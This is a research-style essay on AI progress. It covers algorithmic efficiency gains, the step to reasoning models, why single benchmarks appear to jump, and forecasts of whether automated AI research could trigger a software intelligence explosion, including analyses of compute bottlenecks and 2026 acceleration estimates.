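Using figures from an earlier version of the paper by Gundlach and colleagues, Forethought calculates that efficiency rose about 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025 as compute grew. If training runs had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP, the gain would have been 155-fold, mostly from the transformer, and efficiency would have doubled about every thirteen months instead of every seven. These figures may understate the effect of scale because they assume that mixture-of-experts models give a constant twofold gain. Two later studies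 found that the gain from these models increased with compute. One found a gain of 7x at 10²² FLOP, and the other found 20x at 10²⁰.

One proposed international agreement would cap training runs at 10²⁴ FLOP and also restrict research on algorithms, because the compute needed for a given capability seems to fall threefold a year. If most of that fall depends on larger runs, the cap alone could hold back progress for longer than people have assumed. By the same reasoning, slowing algorithmic progress would be difficult while compute keeps growing. Past improvements are an uncertain guide, though, because larger runs may make some methods useful that nobody has yet had reason to try.

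### Byrnes's conclusion about takeoff

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (Byrnes, 2026) relies on the same experiments. Byrnes estimates that, apart from the transformer and the correction to its training data, better learning algorithms have made training less than ten times more efficient since 2018. That is about 30% a year, far below Epoch AI's estimate of threefold a year. He attributes much of the other progress to better data, methods for handling longer texts, and engineering that makes better use of particular chips. New kinds of training, such as reinforcement learning, also matter, but he thinks a single efficiency figure can't describe them.

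Byrnes checks the account against nanochat, a small language model that matches the performance of OpenAI's GPT-2. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019, and training nanochat costs $73, about 600 times less. He suggests that the reduction could come from cheaper hardware (6x), better data (8x), learning algorithms (5x) and engineering (2.5x). He chose these factors to multiply to 600 and presents them only as a plausible breakdown.

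Byrnes links takeoff speed to how quickly researchers get close to the best possible version of a new method. If this usually takes many thousands of person-years, a new paradigm will improve gradually after its first success. If it happens quickly, the paradigm will be near full strength from the start. Byrnes thinks the history of language models favours the second possibility, because researchers found so few large improvements to the transformer in eight years. He expects the future paradigm he predicts to get there even faster, because it would need so little data and compute.

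Improvement may have been slow because the early transformer was already close to the limit of what such a network can do, as Byrnes supposes, or because it was far from the limit but hard to improve. In the second case, his figures suggest a slower takeoff. At 30% a year, closing the thousandfold gap in Greenblatt's example would take about 26 years instead of six. Nobody knows how efficient the best possible transformer would be, so the record doesn't show which explanation is right. Byrnes says that he wrote the analysis quickly, has no experience of training language models, and doesn't consider the analogy strong evidence.

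### The step to reasoning models

OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini on 12 September 2024, when some people in the industry were claiming that pretraining had stalled. This is the closest recent case to a plateau followed by a new method, although the old method was still improving. GPT-4.5, the last leading model that Epoch AI counts as non-reasoning, scored 137.6 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) in February 2025, up from 130 for the best such model eight months earlier.

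That earlier model was Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released on 20 June 2024. It was also the best model of any kind until o1, so the step between them can be converted into years with AI Impacts' measure of jumps. o1-preview scored 135.8, a gain of 5.8 points. According to Epoch AI, the best score had been rising by about 8 points a year before April 2024, which makes the gain worth 0.72 years of earlier progress. Only 0.23 years had passed, so

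5.8 ÷ 8 − 0.23 ≈ 0.5 years

The first reasoning model was therefore about half a year ahead of the trend. If the earlier rate was 6 points a year, as Epoch's figures for non-reasoning models since 2023 suggest, the lead was about nine months. Either lead is far shorter than the ten-year minimum for a moderate jump in AI Impacts' study.

The step is also small compared with the usual variation between models. The older trend predicted a score of about 132.6 for that week, and Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of 127 to 138 for the next leading non-reasoning model. Both o1-preview and o1-mini, which scored 136.6, fall inside that interval, so the scores alone gave little reason to suspect a new method.

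Ho and Berg, cited by Gundlach and colleagues, estimate that the change from conventional to reasoning models improved performance about as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. That is a little less than a year of progress if compute grows fourfold and algorithms improve threefold each year. The estimate roughly matches the step in the ECI, but reasoning models also cost more per use.

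### The change of slope

The faster progress that followed the first reasoning models raised scores much more than the initial jump did. On the older trend, the best ECI score would have been about 145 in September 2026. GPT-6 Astra scored 166, more than three years ahead of that trend. When the first reasoning models came out, the line fitted to reasoning models was already about 5 points above the older one. The other 15 or so points accumulated over the next two years because the new line is more than twice as steep.

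It is less clear whether reasoning caused the change. Epoch AI found that growth in the best score accelerated by 90%, to about 15 points a year, but dated the change to April 2024, five months before o1. METR's time horizons showed a smaller acceleration, of 40%, starting in October 2024.

The April date doesn't rule out reasoning models as the cause. A trend line that can bend at one point but cannot jump will date a change that includes a jump too early, because it has to start rising sooner to reach the higher level. The gap between the two lines described above is nearly 5 points and shrinks by 8 points a year as they are extended backwards, so they meet in about February 2024. A fit of this kind could therefore date the acceleration to early 2024 even if the whole change happened in September.

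The Chinese developer DeepSeek built its reasoning model R1 from the same pretrained network as its V3 model, so comparing the two is a more direct test. According to Epoch AI, V3 scored 133.1 in December 2024 and R1 scored 139.7 less than four weeks later. The 6.6-point gain equals about a year of progress at the older rate. The reasoning version of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash scored only about one point higher than the original model, though the original's score is very uncertain.

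Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares eight types of curve by fitting each to earlier data and testing how well it predicts later results. On the ECI, METR's time horizons and a combined index of mathematics tests, two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, performed best overall. Several other accelerating curves also did well, so the data don't settle the exact rate. Developers were also using more compute for each answer and more reinforcement learning, and the comparison can't separate their effects from that of reasoning itself.

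The fourth measure, based on a set of unusual programming tasks called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. WeirdML gives a model only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not emphasised. It also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a change would be hard to detect. The other three measures mostly test mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers. The acceleration may have been much weaker in other kinds of work.

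The index also has a scale problem. *General capability* argues that distances on such a scale depend on modelling assumptions, as they do for IQ, and that the choice of benchmarks depends partly on which models people want to test. This matters less for the 2024 step, which compares models of similar ability, than for a trend that runs from 130 to 166. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which sets out the index's method, does show that the calculation uses no information about dates or compute, so the method doesn't build in a trend.

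Time horizons provide a partial check. Epoch AI reported that when the ECI was launched, a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double every 4.3 months, which matches METR's estimate of 131 days for the period since 2023. At 8 points a year, it would double every 7.5 months, close to the older trend of seven months.

### If reasoning models had come later

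The gain from reinforcement learning on chains of thought may also depend on scale, because a model has to solve a problem at least occasionally before training can reward the successful attempts. Forethought cites work in which small models trained this way stopped improving at a much lower level than large ones, but considers the evidence inconclusive. Gundlach and colleagues measured the gain from transformers at different amounts of compute, but nobody has done the same for this kind of reinforcement learning.

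If the method does work better on stronger models, discovering it later would have produced a larger jump. If developers had discovered it only in September 2026 and gone straight from the older trend to GPT-6 Astra's score, the jump would have been about 20 points instead of 6, equal to more than three years of earlier progress.

That is probably too high, because much of the rise after 2024 required work that a late discoverer would also have had to do: creating training tasks, writing programs to check the answers, and scaling up reinforcement learning. Larger budgets could have shortened this work but not eliminated it. A likelier result is a smaller first step, followed by one or two years of very fast progress. The fast progress might not have lasted in either case, since Ord expects the returns from scaling up reinforcement learning to diminish from 2027.

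### Why single benchmarks seem to jump

Individual tests show much sharper jumps than the ECI. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games, the best AI score rose from 0.5% to 62.7% in six months of 2026. Over roughly the same period, the best ECI score rose from about 159 to 166, in line with its trend.

Part of the difference comes from the fact that a benchmark score can't go below 0% or above 100%. Epoch AI models the score on each benchmark as an S-curve, in which a wide range of abilities give nearly the same score near either end. If *x* is a model's ability, *b* the difficulty of the test and *a* its steepness, then

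score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*a*(*x* − *b*)))

Under this formula, the logarithm of score ÷ (1 − score) rises in a straight line as ability improves steadily. For ARC-AGI-3 it went from −5.3 to 0.5. If that rise had been perfectly steady, the scores would have looked like this:

| Month | −6 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.002% | 0.5% | 3% | 20% | 63% | 92% | 99.8% |

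Ability improves by the same amount every month, but the score seems not to change for half a year, then rises sharply and levels off. The flat periods are also misleading, because a model may be improving quickly at the bottom of the curve and still improving at the top.

Steady general progress probably doesn't explain the whole rise. In this example the score goes from 1% to 99% in less than ten months, while benchmarks usually take one to three years to saturate, according to Epoch AI. Either ARC-AGI-3 scores rise unusually steeply as models improve, or models improved faster at this kind of puzzle than in general. Developers may also have worked on such puzzles once the test became public. A score of 63% can still matter in practice, since a system that succeeds at one task in 200 is useless for most purposes. But the rise doesn't show that a new method had put AI far above its trend.

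### The index at the end of 2026

Models released in November 2026 gave equally uneven results. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 69.9% on a programming test, up from its predecessor's 56.3%, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. On a test of controlling a simulated robot, the score rose from 27.6% to 64.9%. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, released on 17 November, scored only 5.2 percentage points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional work, but at less than a third of the cost, according to the company's figures in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026).

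If the ECI trend that Epoch AI fitted in September is extended to mid-November, the expected score would be 168, with a 90% interval of about 164 to 174. Even taken at face value, Globaia's score of 174 for Fable 5.2 is only at the top of that range.

According to Globaia, METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled uses Anthropic's own version of the ECI and includes unreleased models. If growth in the public ECI had doubled from 14 to 28 points a year in October 2026, the best score would still take about five months to rise clearly above the range that the old trend predicts.

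## How automated AI research changes the effect of a plateau

If progress stalls while people still do most AI research, the plateau lasts until people find a better method. If it stalls after AI systems have taken over most of the research, those systems can look for a better method themselves, which might take them months instead of the years it would have taken people. Automated research might also keep improving AI software after the supply of chips stops growing.

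### Who looks for the next method

Suppose people would need nine more years to find another advance as important as the transformer, the median wait by Alexander's rule of thumb. If AI systems made all of this research eight times as fast, it would take less than 14 months. But if three of the nine years go on experiments that nobody can speed up, the search still takes three years and nine months, and no speed-up of the rest could bring it below three years. Programmers call this limit Amdahl's law. Anthropic has already met a version of it, according to The Decoder, because human review of code has become the bottleneck there.

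If the plateau starts before AI research is automated, people have to propose alternatives and judge which early results deserve more money, while AI systems write code and run tests. Byrnes expects that language models will never get beyond this role. Existing AI systems could still speed up the eventual takeoff, because once people found a new method, these systems could help tune it and write efficient software for it. Early improvements that might have taken years could then take months. A plateau that began just short of full automation could therefore last a long time and still end in a sharp rise in capabilities.

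A plateau that starts after AI research is automated could still be long. Most AI research improves known methods, so AI systems could do most of it and still fail to invent a new one. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent to a robot that helps pick apples. The robot quickly clears the low branches, but sending it out again brings in very little.

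METR tested AI agents on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. According to The Decoder, contributors had already made training 33 times as fast through 82 successive improvements. METR estimated that people need about 16 hours of work, or $2,500, for each further 1% gain. It then let six AI models spend up to $10,000 each, enough to pay people for about four such gains. The agents found some cheap improvements at first, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars. The test was hard because the agents started from code that people had already optimised heavily. METR also calls its estimate of human costs very uncertain.

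Some evidence suggests that AI systems are also getting better at choosing what to try. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an Anthropic comparison of decisions made during AI research, in which the company's Mythos Preview model beat human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for its 2025 models. But choosing a good next step within a project is much easier than recognising that a whole field needs a different approach.

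### When software progress feeds on itself

The ideas equation, which gave the delay from slower compute growth, also shows when automated research accelerates. As before, *A* is the quality of the algorithms and β is how quickly ideas get harder to find. The exponent λ now applies to all research effort, and is below 1 if researchers duplicate some of each other's work:

growth rate of *A* ∝ effort^λ ÷ *A*^β

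Now let AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. When software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so effort rises in proportion to *A*. Putting *A* in place of effort gives

growth rate of *A* ∝ *A*^(λ−β)

If λ is larger than β, the growth rate rises as the software improves. Researchers usually write this condition as *r* > 1, where *r* = λ/β. Each doubling of *A* takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the previous one.

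Suppose λ is 0.6. If β is 0.5, *r* is 1.2 and each doubling takes about 7% less time than the one before. If β is 0.75, *r* is 0.8 and each takes about 11% more. The difference is small at first, but it builds up. If the first doubling takes a month, the totals are:

| Improvement in software | Time if *r* = 1.2 | Time if *r* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 2x | 1 month | 1 month |
| About 1,000x (10 doublings) | 7.5 months | 17 months |
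| About 1,000,000x (20 doublings) | 11 months | 64 months |

If *r* is above 1, the result is a software intelligence explosion. The formula implies infinitely many doublings within the first 15 months, so it must become inaccurate at some point as software approaches its limits.

An *r* of 0.8 does not produce an explosion, but the first thousandfold improvement still takes only 17 months, compared with more than six years at the recent rate of threefold a year. Takeoff can therefore be fast even with *r* below 1, if automation makes the first few doublings short enough.

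### Davidson and Houlden's estimate

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden, uses this reasoning to make a forecast. Its simulation starts when an AI company can replace each of its researchers with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast, which multiplies its research labour by 900. Compute stays constant from then on.

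Research in their model needs both labour and experiments:

effort = labour^α × experimental compute^(1−α)

With constant compute, *r* becomes αλ/β. The central values are 0.5 for α, 0.6 for λ and 0.25 for β, so *r* is again 1.2, but each doubling takes only about 3% less time than the last.

The same values give the size of the first speed-up. Having 30 times as many researchers multiplies the pace by 30^0.3, or 2.8, because parallel work involves duplication. Thinking 30 times as fast avoids that duplication and multiplies the pace by 30^0.5, or 5.5. Together they make software progress about 15 times as fast. Surveys of AI researchers suggested speed-ups of 10 to 28 times. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median of 8, with a range of 2 to 32, partly because weaker AI systems will already have made some of the easy improvements.

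Their estimate of *r* involves more guesswork. In computer vision, training efficiency doubled about 1.4 times for every doubling in the number of researchers. They double this figure because better algorithms also make AI researchers more capable, then raise it to 4 to include improvements made after pretraining. They then cut it to 3 because experimental compute would no longer grow, to 1.7 because some past methods worked only on larger hardware, and to 1.2 because returns should worsen over time. Leaving out either upward adjustment would put *r* below 1. They use a range of 0.4 to 3.6 and estimate a roughly 60% chance of acceleration.

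They also assume that software can improve by at most 6 to 16 orders of magnitude after research is first fully automated. As software approaches this limit, *r* falls steadily to zero. From a starting value of 1.2, it drops below 1 a sixth of the way to the limit, and progress slows from there.

| Progress at recent rates | Chance that it fits into one year | Chance that it fits into four months |
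|---|---|---|
| More than 3 years | about 60% | about 40% |
| More than 10 years | about 20% | about 10% |

These are years of total AI progress, from compute and software together. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent progress to software, so software alone would have to advance by six years' worth at the recent pace to produce three years of total progress. An eightfold speed-up would achieve that in under a year, even if the pace then stayed constant. The 60% figure therefore depends at least as much on the first jump in research labour as on *r*. Further acceleration matters more for the ten-year figure.

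The forecast assumes smooth trends and leaves out the possibility that the current paradigm stops working soon after automation, or that AI researchers find a radically better one. If language models stalled at that point, progress would fall well short of these figures. But the company would still have 900 times its former research labour to look for a replacement, so this plateau would probably be much shorter than one that began a few years earlier.

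### Whether experiments would hold AI researchers back

The main objection to a software intelligence explosion is that AI researchers, however many a company has, need compute to test their ideas. Once they have made their experiments as efficient as possible, they would need more chips to go faster, and harder ideas would require more experiments.

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) states the objection with a standard formula from economics. If labour and compute both start at 1, the pace of software progress relative to today is

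pace = (½ × compute^ρ + ½ × labour^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The parameter ρ measures how well labour can replace compute. At zero, the formula becomes the one that Davidson and Houlden use, and more labour always raises the pace. Below zero, there is a ceiling that no amount of labour can break through. With compute fixed, and ignoring the loss from parallel work, the formula gives:

| ρ | Pace with 900 times the labour | Highest possible pace |
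|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30x | No limit |
| −0.1 | 17x | 1,024x |
| −0.2 | 10x | 32x |
| −0.4 | 5x | 6x |
| −1 | 2x | 2x |

Economists' estimates for other industries run from about −1.2 to −0.15. Critics at Epoch AI cited a study of US manufacturing that implies roughly −0.4. At that value, even unlimited superintelligent labour could make software progress at most six times as fast as today, and progress would then slow as new ideas became harder to find.

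Forethought doubts that these estimates apply to AI research. They come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied by a factor of about two, whereas automation would change it by several orders of magnitude. They also measure the effect of adding workers, not the effect of making them smarter or faster. In a survey, eight AI researchers guessed that progress would be six times faster if all their colleagues were as good as the best one. Companies can also improve AI in several ways, including small experiments, better data and better supporting software, and they need only one that isn't limited by compute.

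Forethought's strongest reply to the objection that limited compute would slow automated research is that researchers need experiments rather than compute itself, and better algorithms let them run each experiment with less compute. If a given model takes half as much compute to train, a laboratory can run twice as many tests of that size. A critic could answer that only tests close in size to the largest training runs matter. Forethought replies that algorithms have kept improving even though the world can now run fewer of those tests than ten years ago, because training runs have grown faster than the total supply of compute.

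Gundlach and colleagues' results weaken that last reply. If much of the measured progress came from methods whose advantage grows with scale, larger training runs may have hidden a slowdown in the discovery of new methods. We can't tell from the past ten years how fast algorithms improve when the largest runs stop growing, because they kept growing throughout.

Forethought thinks ρ most likely lies between −0.2 and 0, in which case compute would limit an explosion only in its later stages. It gives a 10–40% chance that effective training compute could rise 100,000-fold within a year without new hardware, an increase equal to about five years of recent progress. Davidson and Houlden's figures imply a 20–60% chance of the same increase, but their model doesn't include a limit from compute.

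### Erdil's case for slower feedback

In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, Erdil (2025) accepts that AI will eventually speed up its own development, but expects this to happen through the whole economy. He gives three reasons why research software alone won't be enough. A researcher's job is messy, so automating it should be about as hard as automating other remote work. Progress also needs experimental compute and data. And the most important software improvements seem to work only in large training runs.

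He describes these arguments as not very strong. If they fail, he considers a software intelligence explosion about as likely as not. Overall, he gives a 10% chance that, at some point in the decade after April 2025, algorithms will improve ten times as fast for several months while the stock of compute no more than doubles. His estimate is closer to Davidson and Houlden's 20% than it looks, because theirs assumes that AI has already fully automated research, while his includes the chance that this doesn't happen within the decade.

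Erdil's median forecast for AI that can do all remote work is about 20 years. He estimates that people earn about $20 trillion a year from such work. Nvidia's revenue would reach that level in seven or eight years if it kept growing exponentially. But the revenue of internet companies doubled every year in the 1990s and then grew far more slowly, and Erdil expects a similar slowdown for AI.

He reaches a similar date by comparing AI with the human brain. He estimates that a brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ operations a second, and expects AI to need at least as much compute as the people it replaces. In 20 years, spending $10 trillion a year on improved chips could supply about ten times the computing power of all human brains. This comparison doesn't apply to the next paradigm if Byrnes is right that a brain-like method would need very little compute.

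Revenue at the leading AI laboratories has grown faster than Erdil's forecast for the industry would suggest. But he based that forecast on Nvidia's revenue, which covers the whole industry. Faster revenue growth is also weak evidence about whether AI can improve without more chips.

### If the supply of chips stops growing

On both views, a hardware plateau slows progress if it comes before AI research is automated, because people then have less compute for training and experiments than they otherwise would. The two views differ on the effect of a plateau that comes after automation.

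If *r* is above 1 with fixed compute, a laboratory can keep improving its AI without more chips. AI systems make the software more efficient, which provides more AI labour and speeds up research on the same hardware. A chip shortage that began in 2028 would matter little if automation had arrived in 2027, but could cause a long delay if automation was still two years away. In Erdil's account, the shortage would be a problem even if automation had arrived in 2027, because it would limit experiments, rule out large-scale methods and prevent companies from using their growing revenue to expand.

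An appendix to the paper by Cunningham and colleagues describes an extreme version of the second view. Let *A* be the quality of algorithms, *T* training compute and *C* capability. The usual assumption is *C* = *A* × *T*, so better algorithms always help. The alternative is that algorithms help only up to the amount of compute available:

*C* = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*

Suppose *A* and *T* both start at 100.

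| Stage | Capability if *C* = *A* × *T* | Capability if *C* = min(*A*, *T*) × *T* |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| AI makes algorithms 10 times better | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| Compute then rises tenfold | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |

In the last column, automated research produces no visible gains while compute is fixed. When chip production resumes, a tenfold increase in compute raises capability a hundredfold. This algorithmic overhang, the reverse of the usual compute overhang, would make progress after a hardware plateau unusually fast.

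A stock of untested large-scale algorithms might not build up during a hardware plateau, because nobody could check that an algorithm works at large scale without the compute to run it. Cunningham and colleagues also suggest that researchers may have found mostly large-scale methods because compute kept growing. AI systems working on fixed hardware could instead look for methods that suit small training runs, as university laboratories already do. If such methods exist, a hardware plateau would change the direction of research without stopping it.

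### Acceleration that runs out

Automated research could also end in a plateau of its own. Cunningham and colleagues consider a training process with two parts, of which AI can improve only one. If *A*₁ and *A*₂ are the efficiencies of the two parts and their costs add up, overall efficiency *A* follows

1/*A* = 1/*A*₁ + 1/*A*₂

Suppose a process has two parts that each use one unit of compute. If AI makes the second part ten times as efficient, the total falls from 2 units to 1.1. Making that part another hundred times as efficient reduces the total only to 1.001. Even if research on the second part is accelerating rapidly, the whole process can't become more than twice as efficient until someone improves the first part.

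AI is expected to help most where a program can cheaply check the result, such as in work to reduce the cost of inference. New network designs are more expensive to test. People could therefore be left to search for a new paradigm themselves. In that case, AI would exhaust the current method sooner without speeding up the arrival of the next one.

AI might also become much better at optimising algorithms, mathematics and programming while barely improving at less well-defined work. Research inside a laboratory would then accelerate, while most of the economy would change little. But Cunningham and colleagues note that a narrow system might discover an algorithm that learns from little data and keeps learning while in use. That is close to the ability Byrnes thinks language models lack, and it could quickly turn narrow progress into broad progress.

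### What the measurements show in 2026

Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports Anthropic's estimate that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic counts Claude as leading when it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. More than 90% of the work was at this level or the one below, where Claude does large parts of a task under close direction. Claude did not work fully autonomously in any area the company measured.

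Anthropic based its index on internal records such as Slack messages and used a scale from Epoch AI. It acknowledges that no standard method exists for such measurements and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work carries risks, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. The index also measures the share of work, not the speed of progress. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would be only 1.35 times as fast.

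According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic said in its August risk report that it considered its research significantly faster because of AI, but did not yet believe it was moving twice as fast as it would without AI.

METR's November estimate that the pace of progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled draws on the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, scores on the index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. This doesn't contradict Anthropic's August judgement, because METR compared recent progress with earlier progress. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, which by itself would make progress about 1.7 times as fast.

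The true acceleration could be smaller. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* reports METR's warnings that the index covers tasks with easily checked answers and that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow.

In informal polls and interviews, Anthropic employees who used its best internal model reported much larger gains in their own work, saying on average that they were about 12 times as productive as without AI. The gap between 12 and 1.9 is roughly what we would expect if labour is only one input to research. If a twelvefold gain is worth as much as having 12 times as many researchers, software progress would be 12^0.3, or 2.1, times as fast under Davidson and Houlden's central values. If compute accounted for half of all progress and continues to contribute at its old pace, total progress would be about 1.6 times as fast,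 which is inside METR's interval. The agreement could be a coincidence, since the polls were informal and people often overestimate how much AI helps them.

According to a post by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, which appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own, but that the pace could accelerate further. If language models stalled in late 2026, people would therefore still have to lead the search for a replacement, though with much better tools than they had when they developed the transformer.

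### Whether the feedback could sustain itself

Research can speed up without being able to keep accelerating on its own, because AI companies are also adding staff and chips. In September 2026 Cunningham and colleagues estimated whether the feedback from AI alone was strong enough. Their condition is a more general form of *r* > 1. The simple derivation assumed that research effort rises in proportion to software efficiency, whereas they estimate that link from data:

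return to research × effect of capability on research effort × effect of algorithms on capability > 1

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by that of research inputs. Algorithmic efficiency and research inputs are both assumed to triple each year, so the return is 1. Based on the relation between compute and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), making algorithms 1% more efficient raises the index by about 0.065 points. The product of the return, this gain and the percentage increase in research effort per ECI point exceeds 1 only if that increase is more than about 15%.

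The paper compares this with productivity reports from engineers at Anthropic. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 ECI points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an early-2025 model that had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. The engineers later reported that Claude made them four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, that gain is about 9% per point, which makes the product about 0.56. On these figures, acceleration would fade if the number of staff and chips stopped growing. The true effect on research is probably smaller, because engineers tend to overstate their gains and their labour is only part of research.

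The result is sensitive to the first term, though. The paper also lists an estimate that algorithmic efficiency, counting all improvements to training, has been rising tenfold a year. Using tenfold instead of threefold doubles the return to research and lowers the threshold to about 7% per point, so the same 9% would be enough. In a research note for METR (2026), two of the economists call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

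The effect of each ECI point may also be rising. The twelvefold productivity gain that Anthropic's staff reported in the autumn was about double what they had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. If research effort really doubled, the increase would meet the 15% threshold as long as the newer model was no more than about 4.5 ECI points better. Self-reports can't establish that research effort doubled. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish the training compute of models released since 2024 and the shares of research spending that go to staff, experiments and AI labour. OpenAI has said the share of its research compute used for AI coding grew a hundredfold in six months, but it did not say what the share was.
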